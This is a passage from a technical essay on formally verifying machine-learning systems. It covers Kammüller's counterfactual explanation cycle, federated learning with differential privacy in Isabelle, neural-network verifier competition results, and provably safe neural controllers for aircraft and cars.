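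In the example, Bob applies for credit, a classifier refuses him, and the bank's experts can't tell him why. The model is a Kripke structure whose actors are Alice, Bob and the bank. Each applicant has a location, a salary, a date of birth and an ethnicity. The classifier, which Kammüller describes as "effectively a table", maps these four items to yes or no. People can apply for credit, move house or get a promotion. The bank can look up an applicant in the table and record the answer.

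The cycle has three steps:

1. Use attack-tree analysis to find a state in which somebody lacks the desired outcome, which here is approval. Bob's tree is a chain of two steps: he applies, and the bank refuses him.
2. Find a counterfactual, an alternative course of events in which the bank approves the same person. Add whatever made the difference to the precondition of a rule.
3. Try to prove that the rule is true of everybody. If the proof fails, the analysis supplies another refusal, and the cycle goes back to step 2.

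The example needs four decisions:

| Applicant | Salary | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 35K | N3 | Refused |
| Bob, after a promotion | 40K | N3 | Approved |
| Alice | 40K | SE1 | Refused |
| Alice, after moving house | 40K | N3 | Approved |

The two decisions about Bob suggest that a salary of at least 40K is enough. Alice's rejection contradicts this, and her approval after she moves leads to a narrower rule, "at least 40K and living in N3". Kammüller reports that the proof succeeds for this rule, so the cycle stops. Another round that varied the location would show that applicants from mostly Black districts need a higher salary. Kammüller built this bias into the example to demonstrate that a rule can expose it.

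### The rule changes and the classifier stays the same

In the Refinement-Risk cycle, developers respond to an attack by changing the system. In the PCR cycle, the table of decisions stays the same and only its description changes. Kammüller explains that the PCR cycle refines the precondition of an explanation instead of a system specification.

Under Morgan's laws, the rule moves in the opposite direction from a refinement. The contract "approve anyone who earns 40K" guarantees more than "approve anyone who earns 40K and lives in N3", because the second has a stronger precondition. The classifier violates the first contract, so the cycle weakens the contract until the classifier satisfies it. This is a reasonable way to find out what a classifier does. But if the resulting rule shows that the bank requires higher incomes in Black districts, somebody still has to replace the classifier,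 and the cycle doesn't include that step.

The proof in step 3 is possible because the model contains the table and very few people. Isabelle can look up what the classifier would decide about Alice and Bob in every situation they can reach. The claim formally covers every possible actor, but actors outside the model don't count as living in N3, so they satisfy the final rule trivially.

A real classifier would be harder to handle because Kammüller's algorithm uses only its decisions on particular inputs, without a mathematical description of how it reaches them. Even four thousand decisions can't show that the bank approves everyone in N3 who earns at least 40K, since a trained network might reject someone who earns 41K. Without some knowledge of the network's internal structure, one would have to test every input the rule covers.

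This may be feasible for the credit example. Suppose there are 100 postcode districts, 200 salary levels, 20,000 dates of birth and 10 ethnic groups. The full table then has 4 billion rows. At a million decisions per second, a computer could fill it in just over an hour, and one bit per row would take up half a gigabyte. But 20 more yes-or-no questions on the application form would multiply the number of rows by about a million, and filling in the table would take about 133 years.

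Even an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10²³⁶. A table for the face-recognition lock is therefore impossible to build, and so is a proof that relies on one.

### Being able to get credit

There is also a problem with the formula that the rule has to satisfy. For a precondition *pc*, Kammüller asks for a proof of the following, for every person *A*:

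```
AG { s.  pc(A, s)  ⟶  EF { s. A has approval in s } }
```

In words, whenever *A* meets the precondition, some path leads to a state in which *A* has approval. If this holds, *A* can eventually get credit, perhaps after doing other things first, but the bank might not approve an application from *A* now.

The difference matters for Alice, who earns 40K and lives in SE1. The bank refuses her, but she can move to N3, apply again and get approval. The printed rule for applications lets a refused applicant reapply, so unless the model rules out moving after a refusal, the formula is true of her while she still lives in SE1. The first rule, "at least 40K", should therefore have passed the test. A rule with no precondition would also pass if everyone could get a promotion and move to N3, because Bob could then do both and get credit.

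The formula fails only if there is a state in which *A* meets the precondition but can never get approval. The paper instead looks for a state in which *A* meets the precondition but doesn't currently have approval, which is much easier to find. This check would reject even the final rule, because Alice satisfies that rule and has no approval if she has moved to N3 but hasn't applied yet. It would reject nearly any rule, so the cycle would never stop. Step 1 has a similar weakness, because "Bob doesn't have approval" is already true before he applies.

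The worked example reaches a sensible answer by using both standards. The first rule fails because Alice has no approval now, and the final rule passes because people who satisfy it can get approval eventually.

It would be better to store the applicant's data with each decision and prove an ordinary AG formula: in every reachable state, every decision about data that satisfy the rule is a yes. Alice's refusal in SE1 would violate this for the first rule, and later moves would not change that. A precise description of the classifier also needs the converse, that every yes is for data that satisfy the rule. Kammüller's formula doesn't require this, so the final rule doesn't determine whether a rich applicant in SE1 gets credit.

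The original formula does suit one of the purposes that Kammüller takes from the legal literature on explanations, which is to help people get a better decision next time. Alice may well want to know whether she can do anything to get one, but to contest the refusal she needs to know what the classifier does with the data she submitted.

Even as advice, the counterfactuals could be better. Kammüller defines the "closest" alternative by the last state from which both refusal and approval were still possible. A raise to 40K and a raise to 400K both branch off before Bob applies, so they count as equally close, although knowing about the smaller one would presumably be more useful to him.

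### Predicting who will be at school

The same problem appears more clearly in a second case study. Kammüller and Satija (2023), in *Explanation of Student Attendance AI Prediction with the Isabelle Infrastructure Framework*, apply the cycle to a classifier that predicts whether a pupil will be present or absent. Its inputs are the pupil's region, gender, ethnicity, phase of education and transport, the season, and a set of up to four disadvantages, such as having special educational needs or receiving free school meals. The data are real data modified to protect the pupils' privacy.

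The cycle ends with a three-part rule. It predicts "present" for pupils in coastal areas who have no disadvantages, pupils in London who have at most two, and pupils elsewhere who have at most one.

Bob lives in a non-coastal area outside London and has one disadvantage, so the final rule covers him. But at the start of the example, the classifier predicted that he would be absent. The formula still holds for him because the model includes an action that deletes a disadvantage, after which the classifier predicts that he will be present, though real pupils can't delete their special educational needs. The contradiction may have started as a mistake in writing down the rule, but checking the classifier's prediction for Bob's actual data would have revealed it.

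Kammüller and Satija add a theorem to the cycle and check it in Isabelle. If several preconditions each guarantee an outcome, so does their combination by "or", but the combined rule is no stronger than its parts. Kammüller and Satija also point out that if the cycle explores every possibility, its rule will be equivalent to the classifier. With, say, five kinds of transport and ten ethnic groups, there would be only 38,400 possible inputs, so a short program could try them all. Attack trees would then be useful mainly for presenting the results, and Kammüller and Satija acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people find such rules easy to understand.

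### Training as a protocol

Kammüller's other approach avoids tables by modelling how a network is trained. In federated learning, devices train a network together without sharing their data. A central server sends out the network's current parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Each device, or client, adjusts them to reduce the error on its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data. If one client has 10 records and returns 2 for a parameter, and another has 30 records and returns 3, the new value is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75.

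Kammueller, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing federated learning and differential privacy for GIS systems in IIIf*, brought this procedure into the Isabelle framework for geographic information systems. Kammüller (2025), in *Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage*, extends the work and illustrates it with a swarm of satellites. The model has three transitions:

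- **Distribute.** The server divides the dataset among the clients.
- **Train.** A client *c* calculates *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*, *P*), where *w* stands for the current parameters, *P* for the client's data, *L* for the error and *η* for the size of the adjustment. The symbol ∇*L* is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the error.
- **Average.** Once all the clients have finished, the server combines their results and a new round begins.

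This is an ordinary specification, and one can prove ordinary AG formulas about it, such as that the server never computes a new model before every client has reported. The same condition would worry an analyst, because a single satellite that stopped reporting would keep the whole swarm from learning.

An attack tree could describe that failure if the model had a transition for it, but the printed rules contain only working, honest clients. A dishonest client could send back any numbers. In the example with 10 and 30 records, the smaller client has a weight of 0.25, so adding 4 to its own result would raise the average by 1. Although the framework began as a tool for studying insiders, this formalisation is about privacy and includes no attack tree for such a client and no refinement that would stop it.

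### Differential privacy as noninterference

Keeping data on the devices isn't enough to keep it secret. *Protecting trained models in privacy preserving federated learning* (2024), a British government blog post from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns that trained models can reveal whole images and snippets of text from their training data. It describes differential privacy as the strongest known protection against this.

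Sato and Minamide (2024), in *Formalization of Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be a procedure that involves chance, and let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ by one record. In its pure form, differential privacy requires that for every set *S* of possible outputs,

```
P(M(D) ∈ S)  ≤  e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)
```

The number *ε* limits how much the output can reveal about the record. If *ε* is 0, the two probabilities are equal and the output doesn't depend on the record, which is noninterference with that record as the secret. A positive *ε* permits a small dependence. Kammüller builds on this similarity to define privacy for the federated protocol.

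The printed definition considers two states that the protocol can reach from the same initial state and whose datasets differ by one record. It requires the probability of reaching the first state's parameters to be at most e^*ε* times the probability of reaching the second's.

This departs from the standard definition in two ways. First, all three transitions leave the global dataset unchanged, so any two states reachable from the same initial state have the same dataset. If "differ by one record" means exactly one, no pair of states meets the condition, and every such protocol satisfies the definition, even with *ε* = 0. Second, the definition compares the probabilities of two different outputs within one system, whereas privacy requires comparing the probability of the *same* output under two datasets. So if the condition were "differ by at most one record", which identical datasets meet,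 the definition would apply to some pairs of states but still not express privacy.

A straightforward way to fix both problems is to model two copies of the protocol, start them with datasets that differ by one record, and compare how likely each copy is to produce the same parameters.

### Where does the noise come in?

The printed protocol would not satisfy even the repaired definition, because differential privacy needs randomness and the training rule has none. Suppose the network has a single parameter, which starts at 0, and each round moves it halfway towards the average of the data. With the records 2 and 4, the new value is 1.5. With a third record, 6, the average is 4 and the new value is 2. An observer who knows the first two records and sees 1.5 can be certain that the third is absent. The probability of getting 1.5 is 1 for the smaller dataset and 0 for the larger, so no value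 of *ε* satisfies 1 ≤ e^*ε* × 0.

The protocol's other choices don't help, because they don't change the result. The order in which clients report doesn't matter because they all start from the same parameters. How the server divides the data doesn't matter either, because the weighted average of the clients' adjustments equals one adjustment on all the data together. In Kammüller's framework, the user separately assigns probabilities to paths. The transitions don't determine this assignment, so it could describe a device that adds noise even though the model's training rule doesn't.

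Flower's *Differential Privacy* documentation lists the training data, the gradients and the model's output as places to add noise in federated learning, which Flower is a software framework for. In the Isabelle model, the natural place is the training transition, where a client would add a random number to its result before sending it, so the server would never see the exact value.

Sato and Minamide have already proved in Isabelle how much noise is enough for the Laplace mechanism, a common method that adds a random number from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. The scale, or typical size, of the noise must be the largest change that one record can cause, divided by *ε*. If one record can change the result by at most 0.5, then *ε* = 1 requires a scale of 0.5, and *ε* = 0.1 requires a scale of 5, which is much larger than a true value of 1.5. Larger datasets are easier to protect.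 If there are always at least 1,000 records, all between 0 and 6, one more record can change the result by only about 0.003, so a scale of 0.03 is enough even for *ε* = 0.1.

The developers also have to count the rounds. Under Sato and Minamide's composition theorem, the *ε* values of successive releases add up, so ten rounds with *ε* = 0.1 each give a total of 1. The theorem covers procedures in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as in federated learning.

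Kammüller provides a different kind of composition theorem, which divides the task among the clients. Under this theorem, if each client's result satisfies the privacy inequality, so does the server's average, and the overall *ε* is the largest of the clients' values. The idea is sound for a single round in which the clients add their noise independently and only one record changes, because that record affects only one client's result. But the printed theorem assumes that *every* client's data differ by one record. With 100 clients, 100 records could change at once, and the guarantee could weaken to 100 times *ε*.

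More importantly, the theorem assumes that the clients' results are private and doesn't show how to make them so. Kammüller says the values of *ε* ultimately come from measurement. Measuring a leak can show that *ε* is at least a certain size, but not set an upper limit, because an untested dataset or a cleverer attack might reveal more. An upper limit has to come from a proof about the noise, such as Sato and Minamide's.

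### What an attacker gains

A value of *ε* is hard to interpret, so Kammüller relates it to a measure from cryptography, the attacker's advantage. The attacker sees the output and guesses whether a certain record was in the training data. The advantage is the probability of saying "yes" when the record was there, minus the probability of saying "yes" when it wasn't. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect knowledge.

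The attacker's largest possible advantage follows from the definition of differential privacy. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the attacker says "yes" on the two datasets, the advantage is *p* − *q*. Applying the inequality to the outputs that make the attacker say "yes" gives *p* ≤ e^*ε* *q*. Applying it to the outputs that make the attacker say "no", with the datasets swapped, gives 1 − *q* ≤ e^*ε*(1 − *p*). The advantage is largest when both are equalities, which gives *q* = 1/(e^*ε* + 1) and *p* = e^*ε*/(e^*ε* + 1). It is therefore at most (e^*ε* − 1)/(e^*ε* + 1).

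Kammüller's theorem has a different formula, 1 − 1/e^*ε*:

| *ε* | Largest possible advantage | Kammüller's formula | Best chance of a correct guess, if both cases are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 99.3% |

Kammüller's figures are always higher than the true maximum, so using them as a limit would be safe but pessimistic. But the theorem sets the advantage *equal* to this value, which can't be right for every attacker, since one who ignores the output has an advantage of 0. The argument for the formula is that it is 0 when *ε* is 0 and approaches 1 as *ε* grows, but this is also true of the correct limit and many other formulas.

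The comparison with cryptography also needs care, because Kammüller models the definition on a problem that cryptographers only assume to be hard. An attacker with enough computing power might still solve it. Differential privacy limits the advantage of any attacker, however powerful, without such an assumption.

In the satellite example, the swarm learns to predict temperatures on the Earth's surface, and some locations are secret. Kammüller concludes that an attacker can't tell from the satellites' results whether one measurement shows a sharp rise in temperature. That would be true of one measurement if there were enough noise, but a satellite is likely to measure a secret base repeatedly. Sato and Minamide prove that if *k* records change, the guarantee weakens from *ε* to *kε*. With *ε* = 0.1, ten measurements therefore raise the limit on the attacker's advantage from 0.05 to 0.46. To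 protect a location, the developers would have to treat everything the swarm ever measures there as a single record.

### The procedure and the function

Most of these faults look repairable, and Isabelle already has much of the necessary probability theory. A corrected version could certify that a federated training procedure is differentially private, even for a network with billions of parameters. The proof wouldn't require anyone to understand the network, because it would rely only on the training procedure, whose update rule, noise and number of rounds people wrote in a specification. The privacy guarantee holds for every dataset.

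This generality also limits what such a proof can establish. The training rule is the same formula whether the clients have photographs of faces or temperature readings. A theorem that follows from the rule alone must be true of the networks trained on either, so it can't imply that one of them recognises the owner of a safe. The specification doesn't fix the data, which determine what the network does. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same useless network is still perfectly private, with *ε* = 0.

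Developers can design a training procedure so that the function it produces has a particular property. For example, Zhang and Sun's updates keep a fair network fair at every step. But this works only for a property that somebody can write down and check, and the federated update rule includes no such check. The rule lowers the average error on the training data, but the trained model can still make a bad mistake on any particular new input.

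Neither approach therefore works for the face-recognition lock. The PCR cycle deals with the learned function but needs a table that nobody could fill in. The federated formalisation works at any size but can only protect the people whose photographs were used in training. The manufacturer cannot prove that slightly brighter light never makes the lock accept a stranger it would otherwise reject unless someone reasons about the numbers inside the trained network.

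## Can a neural network be proved to refine a specification?

A trained neural network is a program that reads some numbers, does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. A network with inputs *x* and outputs *y* refines Morgan's specification *y*:[*pre*, *post*] if every input that satisfies *pre* leads to an output that satisfies *post*.

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to decide whether a network refines a specification. It searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies *pre* but produces an output that violates *post*. Finding one shows that the network doesn't refine the specification, and proving that none exists shows that it does. There are usually far too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to analyze whole sets of them at once.

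### A claim about two neurons

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by certain weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Two such neurons are enough to calculate |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, the distance between two numbers:

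```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

For the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, the first neuron outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0, so *y* is 0.7. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, *y* is obviously at most 1, but a verifier has to prove this from the weights.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each neuron in turn. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. So does *h*₂, which means *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method doesn't take into account that *h*₁ and *h*₂ are never both positive.

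Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, the first neuron outputs 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. In each case, the formula for *y* is linear and contains no ReLUs.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from 0 to 1, so ReLU(*z*) ≤ (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

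*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because these bounds are formulas, not just ranges. The best current verifiers combine the two ideas. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network, adjusts their slopes to tighten them as much as it can, and splits cases where the bounds are still too weak.

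### The worst case

A neuron may need to be split into two cases if its input can be either positive or negative. With *n* such neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Usually far fewer need checking, because many neurons never change sign on the inputs considered and one good bound can settle many cases at once.

Still, no method is likely to be fast on every network. The lecture slides *neural network verification by abstract interpretation* cite a 2017 paper by Katz and co-authors for the result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. To see why it is so hard, one can turn a logic puzzle into a network. In the problem 3-SAT, one has to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "*a* or not *b* or *c*". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and build the network like this:

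- For each clause, add a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the example, ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*) does this.
- Inputs can also be fractions, so for each variable add ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1). This is 0 if *a* is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
- Let the output be the sum of all these terms.

The claim "the output is always positive" then has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that decided every such claim in polynomial time would solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

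### What current verifiers can decide

Trained networks need not be as hard as logic puzzles, and the annual competition gives a fair idea of how hard they are. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from the eight teams that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted a year earlier. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 93.8%. Some of its results were:

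| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing some or all pixels of a photograph slightly doesn't change its label (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| The same for small photographs with 100 possible labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| The same for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
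| The same for traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Rewording a sentence doesn't change how a classifier labels it | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The decided tasks include refuted ones, and 37% of the tool's answers were counterexamples. The percentage decided also depends on who chose the tasks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main benchmarks, and in several of those seven it removed the tasks that a basic method could solve. The figure is therefore better for measuring progress between tools than for predicting success on other networks.

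Most of the image tasks concern local robustness, so each proof covers one photograph and small variations of it. A network whose proofs cover more photographs may also be less accurate. One benchmark uses networks trained to make such proofs possible. With changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, one of these networks labelled 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0%. For a network trained against changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

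Ladner and colleagues list 955 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for one verifier, 94 for another, and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include both false proofs and badly recorded counterexamples. The verifier with 955 had a last-minute bug that spoilt its counterexamples, which wouldn't lead anyone to trust an unsafe network.

False proofs are more dangerous, and they are harder to detect because the right answer to most tasks is unknown. The judges penalise a false "proved" only if another tool produces a counterexample. For the vision transformers, the tool ACT answered "proved" on all 200 tasks, while no other tool did so on more than 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere. The designers of the transformer benchmark had filtered out tasks with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof on that benchmark would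 probably go unnoticed. Another entrant, SobolBox, infers its "proved" answers from samples of the network's output. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the judges accepted 204 of them.

Some benchmarks have known answers to catch such errors. One consists of 100 networks built from logic puzzles, much like the construction above, and four tools got all of them right. One of these tools was Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent. Vibecheck came second overall, deciding 3,108 tasks with no incorrect answers. A good record is still weaker evidence than a proof that others can check. The organisers' long-term goal is for every "proved" answer to come with such a proof, which a small independent program could check step by step, much as Isabelle does.

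### When the specification came first

For networks that process photographs, researchers write the specification after training and choose something they can express, such as robustness. In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers knew what they wanted before they trained any networks. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, a family of warning systems that includes ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu had scored the possible advice for each situation to find the best, and stored the scores in a very large table. Other researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less memory.

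Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. It takes five numbers about the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is selected. Ten properties describe what the networks should do. One requires, roughly, that "clear of conflict" not be selected when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 tasks.

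The first attempts at these tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds each, often in about two seconds. They proved 139 and refuted 47, so a quarter of the claims are false, even though the networks were trained to imitate a complete table. Low average error on the table evidently didn't ensure that the networks obeyed the rules everywhere.

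The table was also open to doubt. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, recall that Jeannin and co-authors had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe, so a network that copied its advice perfectly would have copied its mistakes too. Even if all 186 properties held, the aircraft might still collide, because each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, while a collision depends on how the aircraft move and on all the advice that follows.

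### Staying inside a proved envelope

Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, connects the single decision with the whole flight. It comes closest to stepwise refinement because developers first prove an abstract controller safe and then show that the network refines it. The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with objects whose motion is described by differential equations. Its proof assistant is KeYmaera X.

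*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains the method with a toy example of a car whose position *p* must stay positive. A controller sets the car's velocity *v* at least once every *T* seconds.

1. **Prove an envelope safe.** A control envelope is a description of every decision that the controller may take. Here it allows any *v* for which *p* + *Tv* > 0. The car then can't reach 0 before the next decision, where the same argument applies again. By induction, *p* stays positive however long the car drives.
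2. **Extract the condition on one decision.** A procedure named ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the values before and after the controller acts.
3. **Write the network's specification.** The network has to meet this condition only in states that the system can be in while the proof holds, which here means *p* > 0. In Morgan's notation, the specification is *v*:[*p* > 0, *p* + *Tv* > 0].
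4. **Verify the network.** If *T* is 1, a network that always chooses *v* = −*p*/2 passes. One that always chooses *v* = −1 fails, for instance at *p* = 0.5.

Teuber and colleagues proved that if the verifier rules out all counterexamples in step 4, the network can replace the envelope and the system will remain safe indefinitely. Tools that use sets of possible states to simulate the network and its surroundings together can usually show safety for only a fixed number of seconds.

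The envelope works like the specification "pick a number strictly between *r* and *q*" in Morgan's square-root program. Both leave a choice open, and the implementer may make it for reasons that play no part in the proof, so training can optimise comfort or fuel use. As with Kammüller's refinement, nothing requires the car to arrive, so a network that always chooses *v* = 0 also satisfies the envelope.

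Real specifications make step 4 harder because standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, while a car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, replaces curves with straight segments that err on the side of safety and divides the specification into pieces that standard verifiers can handle. It then checks exactly whether each counterexample is real or only a result of the approximation. In the aircraft study, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas expanding the specification in the obvious way could have produced 39 trillion.

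That study used an envelope by Jeannin and co-authors and eight networks, one for each piece of advice that the pilot might already be following. These networks advise on climbing and descending and have 270 ReLU neurons each. Teuber and colleagues considered every encounter, within wide limits on height, speed and time, in which the other aircraft flies level. The results were:

| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions of counterexamples |
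|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | None |
| Six kinds of advice to climb or descend at a given rate | All unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing as instructed when the network advises a descent, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Finding the first counterexample for each unsafe network took between two and 83 minutes. The remaining time went into finding all the others, which could help developers retrain the network or decide where to use a substitute.

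The two positive results are proofs about learned components, but narrow ones. When Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found counterexamples for those two networks too. They also left out the advice "clear of conflict", as did the envelope's proof.

### The car that learned not to brake

Prebet and colleagues applied the same steps to a car on a single-lane motorway. Their envelope lets the car do anything that still leaves room to stop if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both cars brake at 5 m/s², each is 5 metres long, and the controller acts once a second. Our car drives at 30 m/s and the one in front at 20 m/s, so they need 90 and 40 metres to stop. The formulas then give these limits, measured between the same points on the two cars:

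- Below 55 metres, a crash may be unavoidable, so the specification requires nothing.
- Between 55 and 85 metres, the network must brake.
- Between 85 and 120 metres, it may also hold its speed.
- Beyond 120 metres, it may accelerate at up to 5 m/s².

The network outputs scores for "brake", "idle" and "accelerate" rather than an acceleration, and the highest score determines the action. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second, more concrete envelope with three scores and proved in KeYmaera X that it refines the first. The comparison ignores the scores, as an abstraction map would. KeYmaera X took about three minutes to check all the proofs about the envelopes and the specification, though people had to write them first.

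The work exposed an error before anyone had verified a network. In the networks that came with the case study, "brake" meant lowering a target speed. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by lowering the target to 15 m/s and speeding up. The specification said that braking slows the car down, so a proof based on it would not have applied to those networks. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network for which "brake" meant slowing the car down.

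In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions of counterexamples for the new network. Prebet and colleagues ran the simulator from one point in each region and saw 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. When they made the car in front brake hard, there were 3,593 crashes. The failures were partly due to the simulator, because its other drivers hardly ever make emergency stops and the network had little chance to learn about them.

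So they trained another network and made the car in front start an emergency stop with a 15% probability at each step. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make it easier to verify. The network completed 1,000 test runs with a braking car without crashing. If those runs were a random sample, this gives 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for similar starting positions. Yet the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes with normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking car. In a few of these cases, even full braking didn't prevent a crash, because the simulator calculates movement in steps that are too coarse.

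The runs started from random positions, while the verifier searched specifically for bad ones. An attacker who controls the car in front could create bad positions on purpose.

Therefore, neither network refines the envelope, and the method mainly produced a list of faults here. The same formula can also be used as a run-time monitor that overrides unsafe decisions. This use doesn't require the network to be correct.

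### What retraining does to the proof

The motorway study also shows which parts of a proof developers can reuse after retraining a network. The safety proof for the envelope doesn't depend on the network's weights, so Prebet and colleagues didn't have to redo it for their second network. Developers do have to verify the network itself again from the start, because that verification depends on every weight.

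Even a small change to a network can invalidate a proof about it. Suppose further training raises the two output weights in |*x*₁ − *x*₂| from 1 to 1.05. The largest output is now 1.05, so the claim "at most 1" is false. If the developers need only "at most 1.2", one proof can cover all output weights between 0 and 1.2, because only one of the neurons can be positive at a time. Ladner and colleagues mention that the latest version of NNV, one of the competing tools, can handle weights that vary in this way. Such a proof would still hold after an update that keeps the weights within the limits, but wider limits make the bounds looser and the proof harder.

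Otherwise, developers can verify the network after each round of training. This would be practical for the small networks above, where a check takes minutes or hours. It would not suit a network that keeps learning while in use, since every update would invalidate the last proof.

### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, which is over 7,000 times as many. But parameter counts alone are misleading, because the difficulty also depends on how many inputs the claim covers:

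| Network | Parameters | Inputs that one proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | One photograph with slight changes to some or all pixels |
| Aircraft networks | A little over 10,000 | Every encounter with a level-flying aircraft, within wide limits |

Teuber and colleagues make the same distinction. Verifiers of local robustness sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs but examine only a tiny part of the input space. For claims about the whole input space, Teuber and colleagues considered their own 270 ReLUs to be state of the art in 2024.

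The nearest thing to a verified language model is GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is much older and smaller than current models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test of whether the model's next word stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. For changes of up to 0.002, the method reported that the word would stay the same in 20 of 50 samples. These results are not proofs, because the method relies on an estimate of its error, multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some results were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no wrong results in their tests. The changes are also so small that replacing even one word would probably exceed them.

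Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that the usual verification programs must fit all their matrices into the memory of a single processor. They adapt methods from the training of large models to spread the work over several processors. This makes it possible to calculate bounds for larger networks, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds or reduce the number of cases to split.

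Another option is to verify only a small network that takes its input from a large one, as in the competition's sentence classifiers. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons classifies them by, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. To allow for rewording, the designers generated variants of a sentence and took the smallest box that contains all their numbers. The verifier then proves that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so a new way of asking the question may produce numbers outside the box.

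The manufacturer of the face-recognition lock is in a similar position. For one photograph of a stranger, current tools could probably decide whether slightly brighter light leads to acceptance, even for a fairly large network, because only the brightness varies. The manufacturer could repeat this for 10,000 photographs. A proof for every possible photograph would be far harder, because it would have to compare two copies of the network over all images. The competition's new specification language can express such comparisons, and one benchmark that uses it apparently tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that raising a certain input never lowers the output. These networks have only five inputs, and the tools found a counterexample in all 50 tasks. The manufacturer still has no postcondition to give the verifier for "the lock accepts only its owner".

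## What can be certified when no specification can be written?

The lock's manufacturer has no postcondition for the network because the refinement lacks an abstraction map from camera images to abstract states.

### The missing abstraction map

In an abstract model of the lock, each state could record whether the owner or a stranger is at the door, which would make the policy easy to write as an AG formula. The concrete lock instead has an image, which is a grid of numbers. To prove that it refines the abstract model, developers need a function that takes an image and returns "owner" or "stranger". For the vending machine, the corresponding function only had to add two numbers. Nobody can write one down for faces, and if someone could, the lock could use that function in place of the network.

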